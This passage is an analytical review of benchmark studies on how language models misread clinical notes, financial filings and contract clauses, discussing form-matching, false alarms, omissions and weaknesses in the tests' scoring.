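The models' success at finding the suspect sentence is less impressive than it looks. Most sentences in an exam note describe symptoms, history and test results, while the planted sentence states a decision, such as a diagnosis or a drug. The prompt also listed the possible error types as diagnosis, management, medication, treatment and causal organism. A model could therefore have quoted whichever sentence named a diagnosis or a drug, without comparing it with the rest of the note. Such form-matching would succeed far more often than a random choice.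 Zhang and Beheshti accept that the prominence of medical terms may explain part of the result, and they don't claim that the models understood what they quoted.

Prominence doesn't fully explain which sentence the models quoted. A model that chose purely by type of sentence would quote the relevant one about equally often in both notes of a pair. The models quoted it in 70% of the faulty notes but, going by the published averages, in no more than about 50% of the correct ones. The error therefore affected which sentence they quoted, even in pairs where it didn't affect their verdict.

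### Stronger models and better prompts

GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model that Zhang and Beheshti tested, had a BCR of 42.3% on MEDEC, compared with 24.3% for the best open model on the same pairs. Their other scores imply that GPT-5 mini caught about 60% of the errors, cleared nearly 80% of the correct notes and got both notes wrong in only about 4% of pairs. Unlike most of the open models, it missed errors more often than it flagged correct notes.

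The full GPT-5 had the opposite problem in Iwase and colleagues' test. It identified the sentence with the error in 96.3% of the 243 faulty English notes, so it must have flagged at least 234 of them. But its F1 was only 0.818, and a model that always reported an error would have scored 0.693. To score 0.818, GPT-5 must also have flagged between 95 and 108 of the 215 correct notes, or 44% to 50%. Its BCR on such notes could not have been above about 56%.

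One of those false alarms concerned a woman with weak shoulders and a rash, correctly diagnosed in the note with dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle disease. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both rewrote the sentence to say that blood tests had shown raised muscle enzymes. The disease often raises these enzymes, but the note doesn't mention such a result. The models changed an accurate note to match what a reader would expect of a typical case.

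False alarms at this rate would be a serious problem in a hospital, where far fewer than half of the notes contain an error like this. Suppose one note in 20 does, and GPT-5 catches every error but also flags 44% of the correct notes. In every 1,000 notes, it would flag 50 faulty ones and 418 correct ones, so only about one flag in nine would be right.

Extra training on the task doesn't necessarily help with this. Iwase and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on similar notes, and it then found the sentence with the error in 90.6% of faulty notes, compared with 76.7% and 64.6% for two doctors. But it correctly judged whether a note contained an error only 62.0% of the time, compared with 81.3% and 68.9% for the doctors.

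A better prompt did help. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, used a program that repeatedly rewrites the prompt. The program runs the current prompt on a batch of training notes, then gives another model the mistakes and the right answers to generate an improved version. It keeps each version that does best on at least one note from a separate set, then combines successful versions.

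Across all the MEDEC test notes, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.9% to 78.5%. Myles and colleagues report accuracy and not BCR, but accuracy sets a lower limit on the BCR. GPT-5 with the optimised prompt was right about 81.6% of the 597 exam notes, so it was wrong about 110. Each wrong verdict can spoil at most one of the 286 pairs, which leaves at least 176 pairs, or 61%, with both notes right. The same calculation gives these minimums:

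| Model | Prompt | Accuracy on exam notes | Minimum BCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Original | 60% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | Optimised | 70% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | Original | 72% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | Optimised | 82% | 61% |

Zhang and Beheshti had measured a BCR of 22.6% for Qwen3-32B on these pairs. The two teams may have run the model with different settings, but a minimum of 37% means that it could do much better than it did with Zhang and Beheshti's prompts. The failure they found occurs in small open models with simple prompts, but not in GPT-5 with a good one.

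The optimised prompt for GPT-5 included instructions to be conservative and accept reasonable variations in practice, along with some medical facts, such as which bacterium usually causes a certain heart infection. Part of the improvement probably came from a better threshold for flagging notes rather than from better reading. With the original prompt, Qwen3-32B flagged 76% of the correct exam notes, and its accuracy implies that it caught about 94% of the errors. Suppose the model gives each note a suspicion score and flags every note above a cutoff, and the scores of faulty and correct notes follow two bell curves of equal width. Moving the cutoff to the best position would then raise accuracy from 60% to about 66%, even with no improvement in telling the notes apart. With the optimised prompt, Qwen3-32B reached 70%.

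The improvement also carried over to the real hospital notes, although the program had used only exam notes. GPT-5's score on the hospital notes rose from 58% to 73%, close to the two doctors' 76% and 77%. Ben Abacha and colleagues had seen a similar gap between exam notes and hospital notes with o1-preview, and suggested that the public exam material had been in the models' training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the hospital notes (72%) than on the exam notes (63%).

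GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. MEDEC probably still leaves some room for improvement, because *MedHELM MEDEC*, Stanford AIMS Lab's database of 13 models' answers to the exam notes, does not list the benchmark as saturated.

### When step-by-step reasoning hurts

An obvious remedy for models that find the right sentence but misjudge it is to have them reason before they answer. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, using 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages, drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations. Each model did the tasks twice, once giving only the final answer and once after being told to work step by step.

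The instruction lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. Weaker models tended to lose more. None of the 13 models that improved gained more than 2.2 points.

Wu and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when the explanations were longest, even in comparison with direct answers to the same questions. Explanations that led to wrong answers contained more numbers and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. Accuracy fell less when an explanation stayed close to the medical concepts in the note. A clinician who reviewed a sample found explanations that treated a patient's past conditions as current. A model can make that mistake if it recognises the name of a disease but misses the words that place it in the past.

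These are correlations, and some of the loss may be unrelated to reading. Wu and colleagues limited one analysis to models that gave a usable answer more than 90% of the time when they reasoned, which suggests that others often failed to answer in the required format.

Other studies found that reasoning helps. In Iwase and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B found the sentence containing the error in 84% of faulty English notes in its thinking mode and in 73% without it. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that OpenAI's open gpt-oss models did better on nearly all the automatically scored benchmarks when set to reason for longer. They also found that models write more on questions they get wrong, which they think is probably because those questions are harder.

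An instruction to write out steps is different from reasoning that a model has learned in training, so the results conflict less than they seem to. In Wu and colleagues' own results, Qwen3-32B averaged 41.0 with its thinking mode on and about 39.3 with it off when asked for only the answer. Instructing it to explain its steps lowered its average by about 6.5 points in either mode.

### Negation, timing and uncertainty in whole records

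Plain negation is probably the easiest of these for current models, judging by the radiology study by Weng and colleagues. It is harder to establish from a whole record that doctors considered a condition and ruled it out, because the lack of any mention doesn't show that they did.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 systems, including ones built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on questions of this kind. The systems searched real hospital records to settle 750 cases. They could answer yes, no, that the record lacked the necessary data, or that the evidence was medically ambiguous.

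In one set of cases, the system has to decide whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It must find the patient's usual level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and check every later measurement for a large enough rise. It also needs the time of the scan, which may differ from the time a doctor ordered it. One high measurement is enough for a "yes", but a "no" requires at least two measurements without such a rise, since a single one could miss the peak. The usual thresholds don't apply to a patient on long-term dialysis, so the right answer there is "ambiguous". A system that only matched "creatinine rose after a scan" to "kidney injury" would get the dialysis patients wrong, even though the question includes a warning about patients whose creatinine doesn't reflect their own kidney function.

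The systems gave the right verdict in 65% to 76% of cases. All 16 also had a response bias towards giving a definite answer. They answered yes or no in a larger share of the unclear cases than they declined to answer in the clear ones. Some correct verdicts rested on shortcuts that the benchmark's rules prohibit. Excluding these verdicts lowered the scores by 5 to 15 percentage points, and they made up about a fifth of the worst system's correct answers.

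The unclear cases are also where the answer key is most open to question. Three other models produced it using detailed criteria that clinicians had approved, and clinicians then reviewed a sample. The three models disagreed on 194 of the 750 cases. The tested systems received a shorter question instead of the full criteria. A system that answered "no" after a single normal creatinine result may therefore have read the record correctly without knowing that the benchmark required two.

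## Regulatory filings: the right line read with the wrong meaning

The meaning of a number in a company filing depends on information outside its table cell. The column heading gives the period, a note above the table gives the scale, and accounting rules determine what the number includes. A model can therefore copy a number exactly, quote the line that contains it, and still misinterpret it. The evidence here concerns financial documents, so the error rates may not carry over to other regulatory submissions, such as applications to approve a drug or medical device.

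### One figure from a bank's accounts

A quarterly report by Bank of America contains the line "Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145", where brackets mark negative amounts. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) asked small language models for the figure for the nine months to 30 September 2025, which is $3,145 million. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the right line but answered −2,874.

Nandula does not give the column headings. Tables in quarterly reports usually show the latest quarter, the same quarter a year earlier, the year to date, and the same months a year earlier, in that order. All but one of the study's 90 filings date from 2026. If this report is from 2026 and has the usual layout, −2,874 is the figure for the first nine months of 2026, and the model chose the right length of period but the wrong year.

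The period is one of six things a reader has to settle before using the number:

| | Correct reading | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Line item | Net change in derivatives | Quoting a neighbouring line about other investments |
| Period | Nine months to September 2025 | Taking the figure from another column |
| Unit | US dollars | Reporting a number of contracts |
| Scale | Millions, so $3.145 billion | Assuming thousands, so $3.145 million |
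| Segment | The whole bank | Attributing the change to one division |
| Accounting rule | Some gains on derivatives stay out of net income | Adding the figure to profit without checking |

In every row but the first, a model could make the mistake while quoting exactly the right line.

### Ten small models on SEC filings

Nandula tested ten open models, with 7 to 21 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions about annual and quarterly reports by 45 large US companies. The answer key came from the companies' machine-readable tags. For 875 of the questions, the model was given the page with the requested figure, an adjacent page and a random one. For the other 125, none of the pages contained the figure, and the correct response was "not found". The models had little searching and no arithmetic to do, so most of their errors must have come from misreading the page or misreporting what was on it.

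The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 82.7% of the 875 questions correctly with a valid quotation, and the worst, OLMo-3-7B, answered 17.1%. Together, the ten models correctly answered 79.2% of questions about current-period figures from the main financial statements, but only about 67% of those about prior-period figures from the same kinds of statement. Ministral-3-8B's accuracy fell from 93% to 65%, while Gemma-3-12B's hardly changed. Some models may favour the latest period, which is what most people want from a filing.

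Accuracy was 46.0% on segments, the divisions or regions that a company reports separately. A segment table may list revenue once for each division, so matching the word "revenue" is not enough to find the right figure. Accuracy was 41.4% on numbers in prose, which have no column heading and may be several clauses away from the period they cover. Part of the drop may have nothing to do with meaning, because a model that gave the right number but misquoted the sentence got no credit.

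### What a quotation check misses

Checking quotations is an easy way to catch invented evidence. Nandula's program accepted an answer if it had the right format, cited a page the model had seen, quoted text word for word from that page, and gave a number found in the quotation. Still, 944 wrong answers to the answerable questions passed every check. Of these, 57% had the right digits with the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were for the wrong item.

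The Bank of America line shows why the first two kinds of error pass the check. It contains four numbers, and a model could report each one in single dollars, thousands, millions or billions. All 16 possible answers would pass, although only one is right, because the program looks for the digits in the quoted line and the information that rules out the other 15 is elsewhere on the page. A wrong item can pass too, but a person who reads the quotation will often notice the wrong label.

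Across the ten models, 5,293 correct figures passed the checks, as did the 944 wrong ones and 73 figures that models gave when the right response was "not found". About one in six figures with a verified quotation was wrong, compared with about one in 20 for Qwen3.5-9B.

The 57% may overstate how often the models misunderstood the scale. The models had to enter the scale in a separate field, so a model might have understood "in millions" and still filled in the field wrongly. On 30 questions the page did not state the scale, and leaving those out lowers the share to 54%. Fixed rules sorted the errors into types, and Nandula did not carry out a planned manual review of the sorting.

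Telling a model which check it had failed and letting it retry raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the checks. A model can pass them by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong number. For Phi-4, 16 of the 177 retried answers ended up wrong but passing.

More reasoning worked better. Five of the ten models have a reasoning mode or an adjustable level of reasoning, and using it cut their combined total of wrong answers that passed from 427 to 243. The pages were the same, so these models had often missed information they could use when they reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B's total fell from 36 to 16, but its accuracy also fell, to 74.6%, mainly because it often ran out of space before answering.

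Nandula suggests that models also quote the column heading and the statement of units. The program would then have to check that the heading belongs to the chosen number, since a model can quote a genuine heading from the wrong column.

### Comparing companies and years

Analysts often need figures from several filings, so they must also find the right passages. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated finding passages from reading them by testing models both with the right passages supplied and with passages found by a search program. Its 7,500 questions draw on 2,472 SEC filings by 43 companies and are divided equally between reading one passage, comparing companies, and tracking one company over several years. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions and reference answers, two models screened them, and people then checked them against the filings.

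The table compares GPT-5's scores with those of human experts. The first column is for a version with web search, and the second gives the best result from five search methods on samples of 500 questions.

| | GPT-5, right passages supplied | GPT-5, passages found by search | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 43.0% | 26.2% | 92.4% |
| Comparing companies | 43.6% | 10.8% | 82.7% |
| Tracking over years | 43.5% | 18.8% | 85.9% |

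GPT-5 scored highest of the 17 models on the last two tasks. Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, did best on single passages, with 57.5%.

The difference between the first two columns comes largely from failed searches. For 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the search found no material on at least one company, which careful reading cannot make up for.

Incomplete answers also account for some of the remaining gap between GPT-5 and the experts, because only complete answers counted as correct. On comparisons, 27% of GPT-5's answers were partly correct and 29% contained factual errors or contradictions. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions and reference answers, yet only 20% of its own answers on single passages were correct, and another 63% were partly correct. Many low scores may therefore reflect missing points rather than misunderstood filings. Three models, including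 GPT-5, graded the answers, and their combined verdicts agreed with human graders about 90% of the time.

Some errors were clearly misreadings. Asked about a share of a company's revenue that fell from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023, a model swapped the years, turning the fall into a rise. A quotation check would miss this error because both numbers appear in the filings. In another case, a model credited one company with another's improved cash position.

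The 17 models' average score fell from 29% on single passages to 14% on tracking and 10% on comparisons. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of this to trouble connecting information across documents. But the single passages averaged about 800 words, while the material averaged about 36,000 words for tracking and 44,000 for comparisons, so length could explain much of the fall. Qwen3-14B gave an empty or irrelevant response to more than half of the comparison questions, which is a different failure from confusing two companies. GPT-5's scores hardly changed between tasks.

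Fin-R1 scored 57.5% on single passages but 3.3% on comparisons. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training on financial texts teaches such models to fill gaps from familiar patterns, which would be form-matching. Fin-R1's small size and the very long inputs could also explain the drop. The effect of the financial training is unknown because Jiang and colleagues did not test the model Fin-R1 was built from.

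### Knowing which accounting rule applies

Readers have to calculate some figures from other lines in a filing. One measure of the capital invested in a company excludes liabilities that bear no interest, but a balance sheet does not mark which ones those are. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "notes payable" in Chinese accounts is usually money owed to suppliers, without interest. A reader who takes it for a loan because of its name will get the wrong total, even if the digits and arithmetic are correct.

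Reporting periods need similar care, because Chinese interim reports give totals since the start of the year. To find a company's profit for the twelve months to June 2025, a reader adds the first half of 2025 to the whole of 2024 and subtracts the first half of 2024. If those profits were 60, 100 and 45 million yuan, the twelve-month profit would be 115 million. Doubling the latest half-year would give 120 million, which looks just as plausible.

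Tong and colleagues gave models full-length statements from Chinese companies and asked for calculated figures, with or without the formula in the prompt. At least two of three financial experts had to agree on each answer in the test set. Some questions required one value, and others required a table in which every value had to be right.

| | One value, with formula | One value, without | Table, with formula | Table, without |
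|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |

The models had the same statements in both conditions, so they did worse without the formula because they either did not know it or used a different one, not because they failed to find or read the lines. Using a different formula is not necessarily a mistake, since analysts define measures such as free cash flow in more than one way. Even with the formula, more than a fifth of the single values were wrong, and the scores don't show how many of those errors came from picking the wrong column and how many from arithmetic.

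Tong and colleagues also argue that producing a table reduces a model's capacity to reason, but the scores don't support this well. A table has 7.75 values on average, so if Gemini got each value right 79.6% of the time, independently of the others, only about 17% of its tables would be perfect. In fact 70.7% were, so it must have been more accurate per value in the tables than on the single questions.

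An auditor who finds an error also has to identify the accounting standard it breaches. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now very old, could do this in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*. They took statements from S&P 500 companies, invented transactions that added up to each line, and had GPT-4 plant errors such as a wrong number, a missing row or a liability listed as an asset.

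Both models correctly judged every sampled statement as right or wrong. When a statement contained one error, GPT-4 located the faulty entry 73.7% of the time but identified the breached standard only 26.2% of the time. When there were several errors, the rates fell to 58.7% and 19.3%. The gap suggests that GPT-4 could compare a table with its transactions but often could not identify which rule a mismatch broke. However, a separate search program matched the models' output to a standard, and GPT-4 had generated the answer key while planting the errors. Some of the failures could therefore come from the search program or from mistakes in the key.

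### Finding planted errors

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents that includes prospectuses, contracts and research reports. GPT-4o inserted 4,123 errors of 15 types, ranging from impossible dates to contradictory clauses. Five financial experts checked the errors, three for each one, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.89. To get credit, a model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

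GPT-4o had the highest F1, 0.483. On a separate set of 56 English documents, GPT-5 reached 0.534. The human baseline, an average of 0.636 on 100 of the main documents, came from two second-year finance students, not professionals. The best scores on share and bond prospectuses, which were the documents most like regulatory filings and among the longest, were only about 0.15 and 0.10.

GPT-4o's F1 was 0.81 for wrong units, 0.16 for contradictory figures and 0.09 for calculation errors. Many of the planted unit errors clash with what any reader would expect, which may explain why the score for units is higher than Nandula's results would suggest. One gives a drinking-water project a planned duration of 180 hours instead of 180 days, and a model can catch that just by knowing what such documents usually say. When a document gives the same tax rate as 6% in one place and 8% in another, both figures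 look normal, so the reader has to compare them to find the error.

GPT-4o found 60% of the contradictory figures, but only 9% of the contradictions it reported were scored as correct. Some of the rest may have been real errors that nobody had marked, since He and colleagues counted 187 errors in a comparison set of 50 real documents. GPT-4o also had an advantage over the other models because it had planted the errors and helped filter them.

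### Correct arithmetic, wrong conclusion

A model can do a sum correctly but misunderstand what the result means. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) asked 14 models whether annual accounts from large US companies were consistent, using 43 original statements and 62 with one number altered. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged at least 95% of the originals as inconsistent, an even stronger response bias than in most of the clinical-note tests.

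Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that the arithmetic was correct in 39. For Cisco, the model added cash, money owed by customers and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because the statement gave current assets of $35.0 billion. Panda's simplified statement left out the items that made up the other $16.8 billion, and GPT-4.1 treated the partial list as complete. The prompt probably encouraged this by including a checklist of sums to verify, and Panda does not claim that the false alarms would be as common with another prompt.

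Claude Sonnet 4 judged all 105 statements correctly, but it relied partly on how the numbers were formatted. Raising $532 million by 0.5% to create an error gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered numbers, the model caught 79% of the errors instead of 100%, still with no false alarms. About a fifth of its original detections had therefore depended on a clue that real accounts would not contain.

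Error labels can also make misreadings look like arithmetic errors. In one task of the 2026 FinReason Cup competition, entrants had to give the figure a company reported and the figure its accounts implied. The organisers recorded an extraction error if the first figure was wrong and a calculation error if only the second was. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, points out that 162 of the 680 test cases involved amounts the company had wrongly reported as negative. In these cases the second figure is just the first with its sign reversed.

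One of the joint winners made 14 errors on those 162 cases. Only three of its errors in the whole test were not labelled "calculation", so at least 11 of its 12 calculation errors were in cases that required no sum. The entry must have either chosen the wrong figure, which the judge model then accepted, or added up other lines when it only had to reverse a sign.

Beskorovainyi inferred the sign rule from all 110 practice cases of this type, because the organisers did not publish the test answers. Entrants did not have to use a language model, and Beskorovainyi's entry was an ordinary program, so the result is stronger evidence about the labels than about how language models read. Beskorovainyi proposes scoring the calculation only in cases where the entrant reported the right figure, so that a misread number no longer counts as a calculation error.

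## Model-written notes and clauses that look complete

In most tests on contracts, clinical notes and filings, a model gives a verdict, a label or a figure. But reviewers also summarise hospital stays, draft care plans and replace clauses that clients can't accept. These writing tasks can expose form-matching that a yes-or-no question hides, because the question shows where to look. "Should this patient restart her blood thinner?" points to one line of the record. When writing a discharge summary, the model has to notice without that prompt that the surgeon stopped the drug for a biopsy and nobody restarted it. A summary that misses this can still have a full paragraph under every expected heading.

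An omission from a draft is harder to interpret than a wrong "yes" answer. The model may have overlooked a point, or it may have left it out because the instructions called for a short draft or didn't ask for that point.

### Omission as a kind of error

An omission is information that the source contains and the document needs but lacks. A reader can check what the source and the document contain, but has to judge what the document needs. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays. For each stay, their program picked ten sentences from the notes that looked important and were missing from the summary. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed all 250 sentences. At least one clinician considered 141 of them meaningful omissions, but both considered only 71 to be meaningful omissions. Even so, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission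 that both confirmed. The clinicians saw no decoys, such as sentences that the summary did cover, so the study can't show how often they would have mistakenly called something an omission.

A draft can be incomplete even if every sentence in it is correct. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) therefore recommends scoring completeness separately from correctness.

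Omissions are also hard to detect automatically, because a missing fact leaves no text to compare with the source. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes in which one note had a single fault and the other did not. They tested eight ways of using a language model as a judge. The judges scored the faulty note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the fault was added or altered content, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%. Listing the facts in the consultation first and then looking for each one in the note helped, but the better version of this method still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

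Three earlier audits of AI scribes, which write clinical notes from consultations, attributed 54% to 86% of errors to omission. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of 565 notes from three commercial products, put the share at 23%. Much of the difference may come from the standard of review. When the 2026 team re-reviewed a sample of suspected errors, 9% were confirmed under a strict instruction and 79% under a lenient one.

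The clearest sign of form-matching in that audit is that two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. Consultation notes usually have such a section, and the software filled it with what the patient had reported. The product may use a fixed set of headings, but a correct note would have left this one empty or recorded that no examination took place.

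### Three models on five clinical cases

A rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance, makes omissions easier to find because it specifies what an answer should contain. In July 2026, Ismail, Chen and Merali used rubrics in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*. Practising clinicians wrote five difficult cases with invented patient data and an ideal answer to each. The team broke the answers into 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and a second clinician reviewed each rubric.

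GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the cases, and a clinician decided which criteria each answer met. The three models also graded the answers. If at least two of them disagreed with the clinician, the clinician reviewed the decision and made the final call. The table shows how many criteria of each kind the models met.

| | Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
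|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 5 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 5 (100%) |
| Following instructions | 8 | 7 (87.5%) | 7 (87.5%) | 7 (87.5%) |
| Safety | 67 | 26 (38.8%) | 27 (40.3%) | 30 (44.8%) |
| Reasoning | 123 | 35 (28.5%) | 38 (30.9%) | 52 (42.3%) |
| Extracting facts | 3 | 1 (33.3%) | 1 (33.3%) | 1 (33.3%) |

Ismail and colleagues conclude that models have essentially solved format and style but not clinical reasoning or safety. The percentages are shares of criteria pooled across the five cases, not shares of answers, and the high ones are based on very few criteria. A model that met style criteria only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 attempts. Some of the 184 criteria also count in more than one category, since the category totals add up to 206.

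Case selection also contributed to the gap, because the team kept a case only if the three models' average score was below 0.60. Reasoning and safety make up most of the rubrics, so this rule more or less guaranteed low scores on them, while the few style criteria had little effect on which cases were kept. No clinicians took the same test, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models did worse than a doctor would have.

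The study's main finding is that the models met 80–90% of the ten trivial criteria but only 32–42% of the 108 critical ones. All three models missed the same 55 critical criteria, 33 of them in a single case, a woman pregnant with twins who had severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The other 22 were among the 70 critical criteria in the remaining four cases. Claude met 45 critical criteria overall and at most five in the pregnancy case, so it met at least 40 of the other 70, or 57%.

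The central criterion in the pregnancy case was that labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, is a *relative* contraindication in asthma, so a doctor should weigh its benefits against the risk of narrowing the patient's airways. The models instead ruled the drug out. Their answers accounted for the risk but were more cautious than the criterion, so this was not an omission. If other criteria also assumed that labetalol was an option, the models may have lost many points for this one decision.

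Newer models would probably do better. Ismail and colleagues cite a top score of 32% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations that researchers also score with rubrics. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports 41% for GPT-5.6-sol, even after a deduction for long answers.

### One missing inference

All three models also missed a criterion about a patient admitted with heart failure. The heart releases a hormone called BNP when it is under strain, so a high level suggests that the body is overloaded with fluid. This patient's BNP had fallen from 1240 to 680.

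To use this result, a reader has to put the two values in order, see that the BNP level has dropped by 45%, recognise that the strain on the heart is easing, and weigh this against the admission diagnosis. If the patient is still unwell, something other than fluid may be the cause. The case appears to be the one in which the patient was poisoned by digoxin, a drug prescribed for heart failure. All three models kept the admission diagnosis, and none used the falling BNP as evidence against continuing overload.

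A note can contain this mistake and still look complete. An invented example might read: "Diagnosis: decompensated heart failure. BNP: 680 (1240 on admission). Plan: continue diuretics." Both figures are correct and under the right heading, and the plan is a usual one for heart failure. But the note omits that the BNP figures cast doubt on the diagnosis.

Form-matching would produce a note like this, but so could reasonable clinical judgement. A BNP of 680 is still high, so a doctor might think that some excess fluid remained. The model might also have used the trend without mentioning it in the note, and would then get no credit for it. Reversing the two values would help distinguish these explanations. If BNP had risen from 680 to 1240, continuing fluid overload would be much more likely, and the assessment should change. Ismail and colleagues did not test edited versions of their cases.

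### Contract clauses that leave the question open

"This Agreement shall be governed by applicable law" sounds like an ordinary contract clause but doesn't choose a law, which is the function of a governing-law clause. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, September 2026) includes it among its examples of problematic drafting.

Four small models drafted 22 types of clause for contracts with businesses, consumers and government bodies. Each prompt targeted one of 34 possible failures, which fall into eight groups: legal invalidity, breach of regulations, mismatch with the context, incompleteness, badly allocated risk, internal inconsistency, ambiguity and untrustworthy content. That makes 22 × 34 × 3 = 2,244 prompts per model, or 8,976 clauses in all. The published risk levels cover 8,869 of them.

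Narayanan and Singh marked each clause from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (highly dangerous) on nine dimensions and used its worst mark as its overall risk level. They chose this rule because, in an average, good marks for style could mask one serious legal defect.

| | Level 1: ready to use | Levels 2–3 | Levels 4–5: serious problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 44.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 44.4% | 25.6% |
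| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 61.2% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 62.8% | 27.9% |

Only seven clauses reached level 5. Many of the quoted faults are omissions. Qwen wrote that the parties would resolve disputes "appropriately", without naming a court, an arbitrator or a procedure. GPT-5.4 Nano capped a supplier's liability at the fees paid but left out exceptions for fraud and breach of confidentiality. A supplier's lawyer might leave out some of those exceptions on purpose, so whether this omission is a drafting error depends partly on the client.

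Overall, the models did best on fitting the scenario, internal coherence and formal drafting, and worst on robustness, compliance, risk allocation and clarity. Clarity is a matter of wording, so the results are not simply good form and poor substance. Narayanan and Singh describe Gemini's clauses as fluent, but Gemini's average mark for clarity was 2.44, the same as for completeness and worse than its 2.31 for risk allocation.

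The scoring is also weak evidence about legal quality. Three language models scored the clauses, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was one of the models being tested, and people reviewed only about 10% of the clauses. The robustness mark rated whether a clause would stay stable if the prompt changed, which a judge can't tell from one clause. The overall level was the worst of nine marks, so a bad robustness mark alone could set it. This rule also makes poor ratings common. If each dimension independently had a 10% chance of level 3 or worse, 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% of clauses would get an overall rating of level 3 or worse, close to the actual figure of 59%.

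### Short statements of law

Models did well on both form and substance in a narrower writing task. In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) had them turn paragraphs from judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union into legal propositions, general statements of the law. One proposition was that a state has a general duty to recognise and carry out a judgment forwarded to it under a particular EU measure.

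A final-year law student and a research assistant with a PhD in law scored 100 propositions, half written by GPT-OSS 120B and half by the much smaller OLMo-3-7B. They first checked whether each had the formal components of a legal proposition. Ninety-five did, and the other five failed because they did not state a norm. The experts then gave marks from 1 to 3 for substance and drafting:

| | Average mark out of 3 |
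|---|---|
| Independence from the facts of the case | 2.96 |
| Fidelity to the judgment | 2.95 |
| Generality | 2.65 |
| Overall quality | 2.50 |
| Conciseness | 2.48 |
| Independence from the source | 2.31 |

If no proposition got a 1 for fidelity, an average of 2.95 means that 95% of the marks were 3s. The propositions were therefore about as reliable in substance as in form. They lost more marks for wordiness and for referring to specific legal sources.

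Xu and colleagues also compared well-known judgments with recent ones to check whether the models were relying on memory. Overall quality was higher for the well-known judgments (2.66 against 2.35). Fidelity was almost the same (2.97 against 2.94), so memory probably doesn't explain why it was high. Each group contained only five judgments, so the difference in overall quality may be due to the particular judgments chosen.

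This task left less room for omissions than a care plan does. The models had the relevant paragraph, the passages it cited and a definition of a legal proposition, and they had to write only a short statement. The rubric also didn't score completeness, so a proposition that accurately restated a minor point and ignored the main one could still have scored 3 for fidelity.

### Other reasons for a gap

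Sometimes an answer is incomplete because the model reached its output limit. In *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), 85 of 86 empty answers had hit that limit. An output limit is unlikely to explain the faulty contract clauses, since the models could write up to 2,000 tokens (word fragments), which is plenty for one clause.

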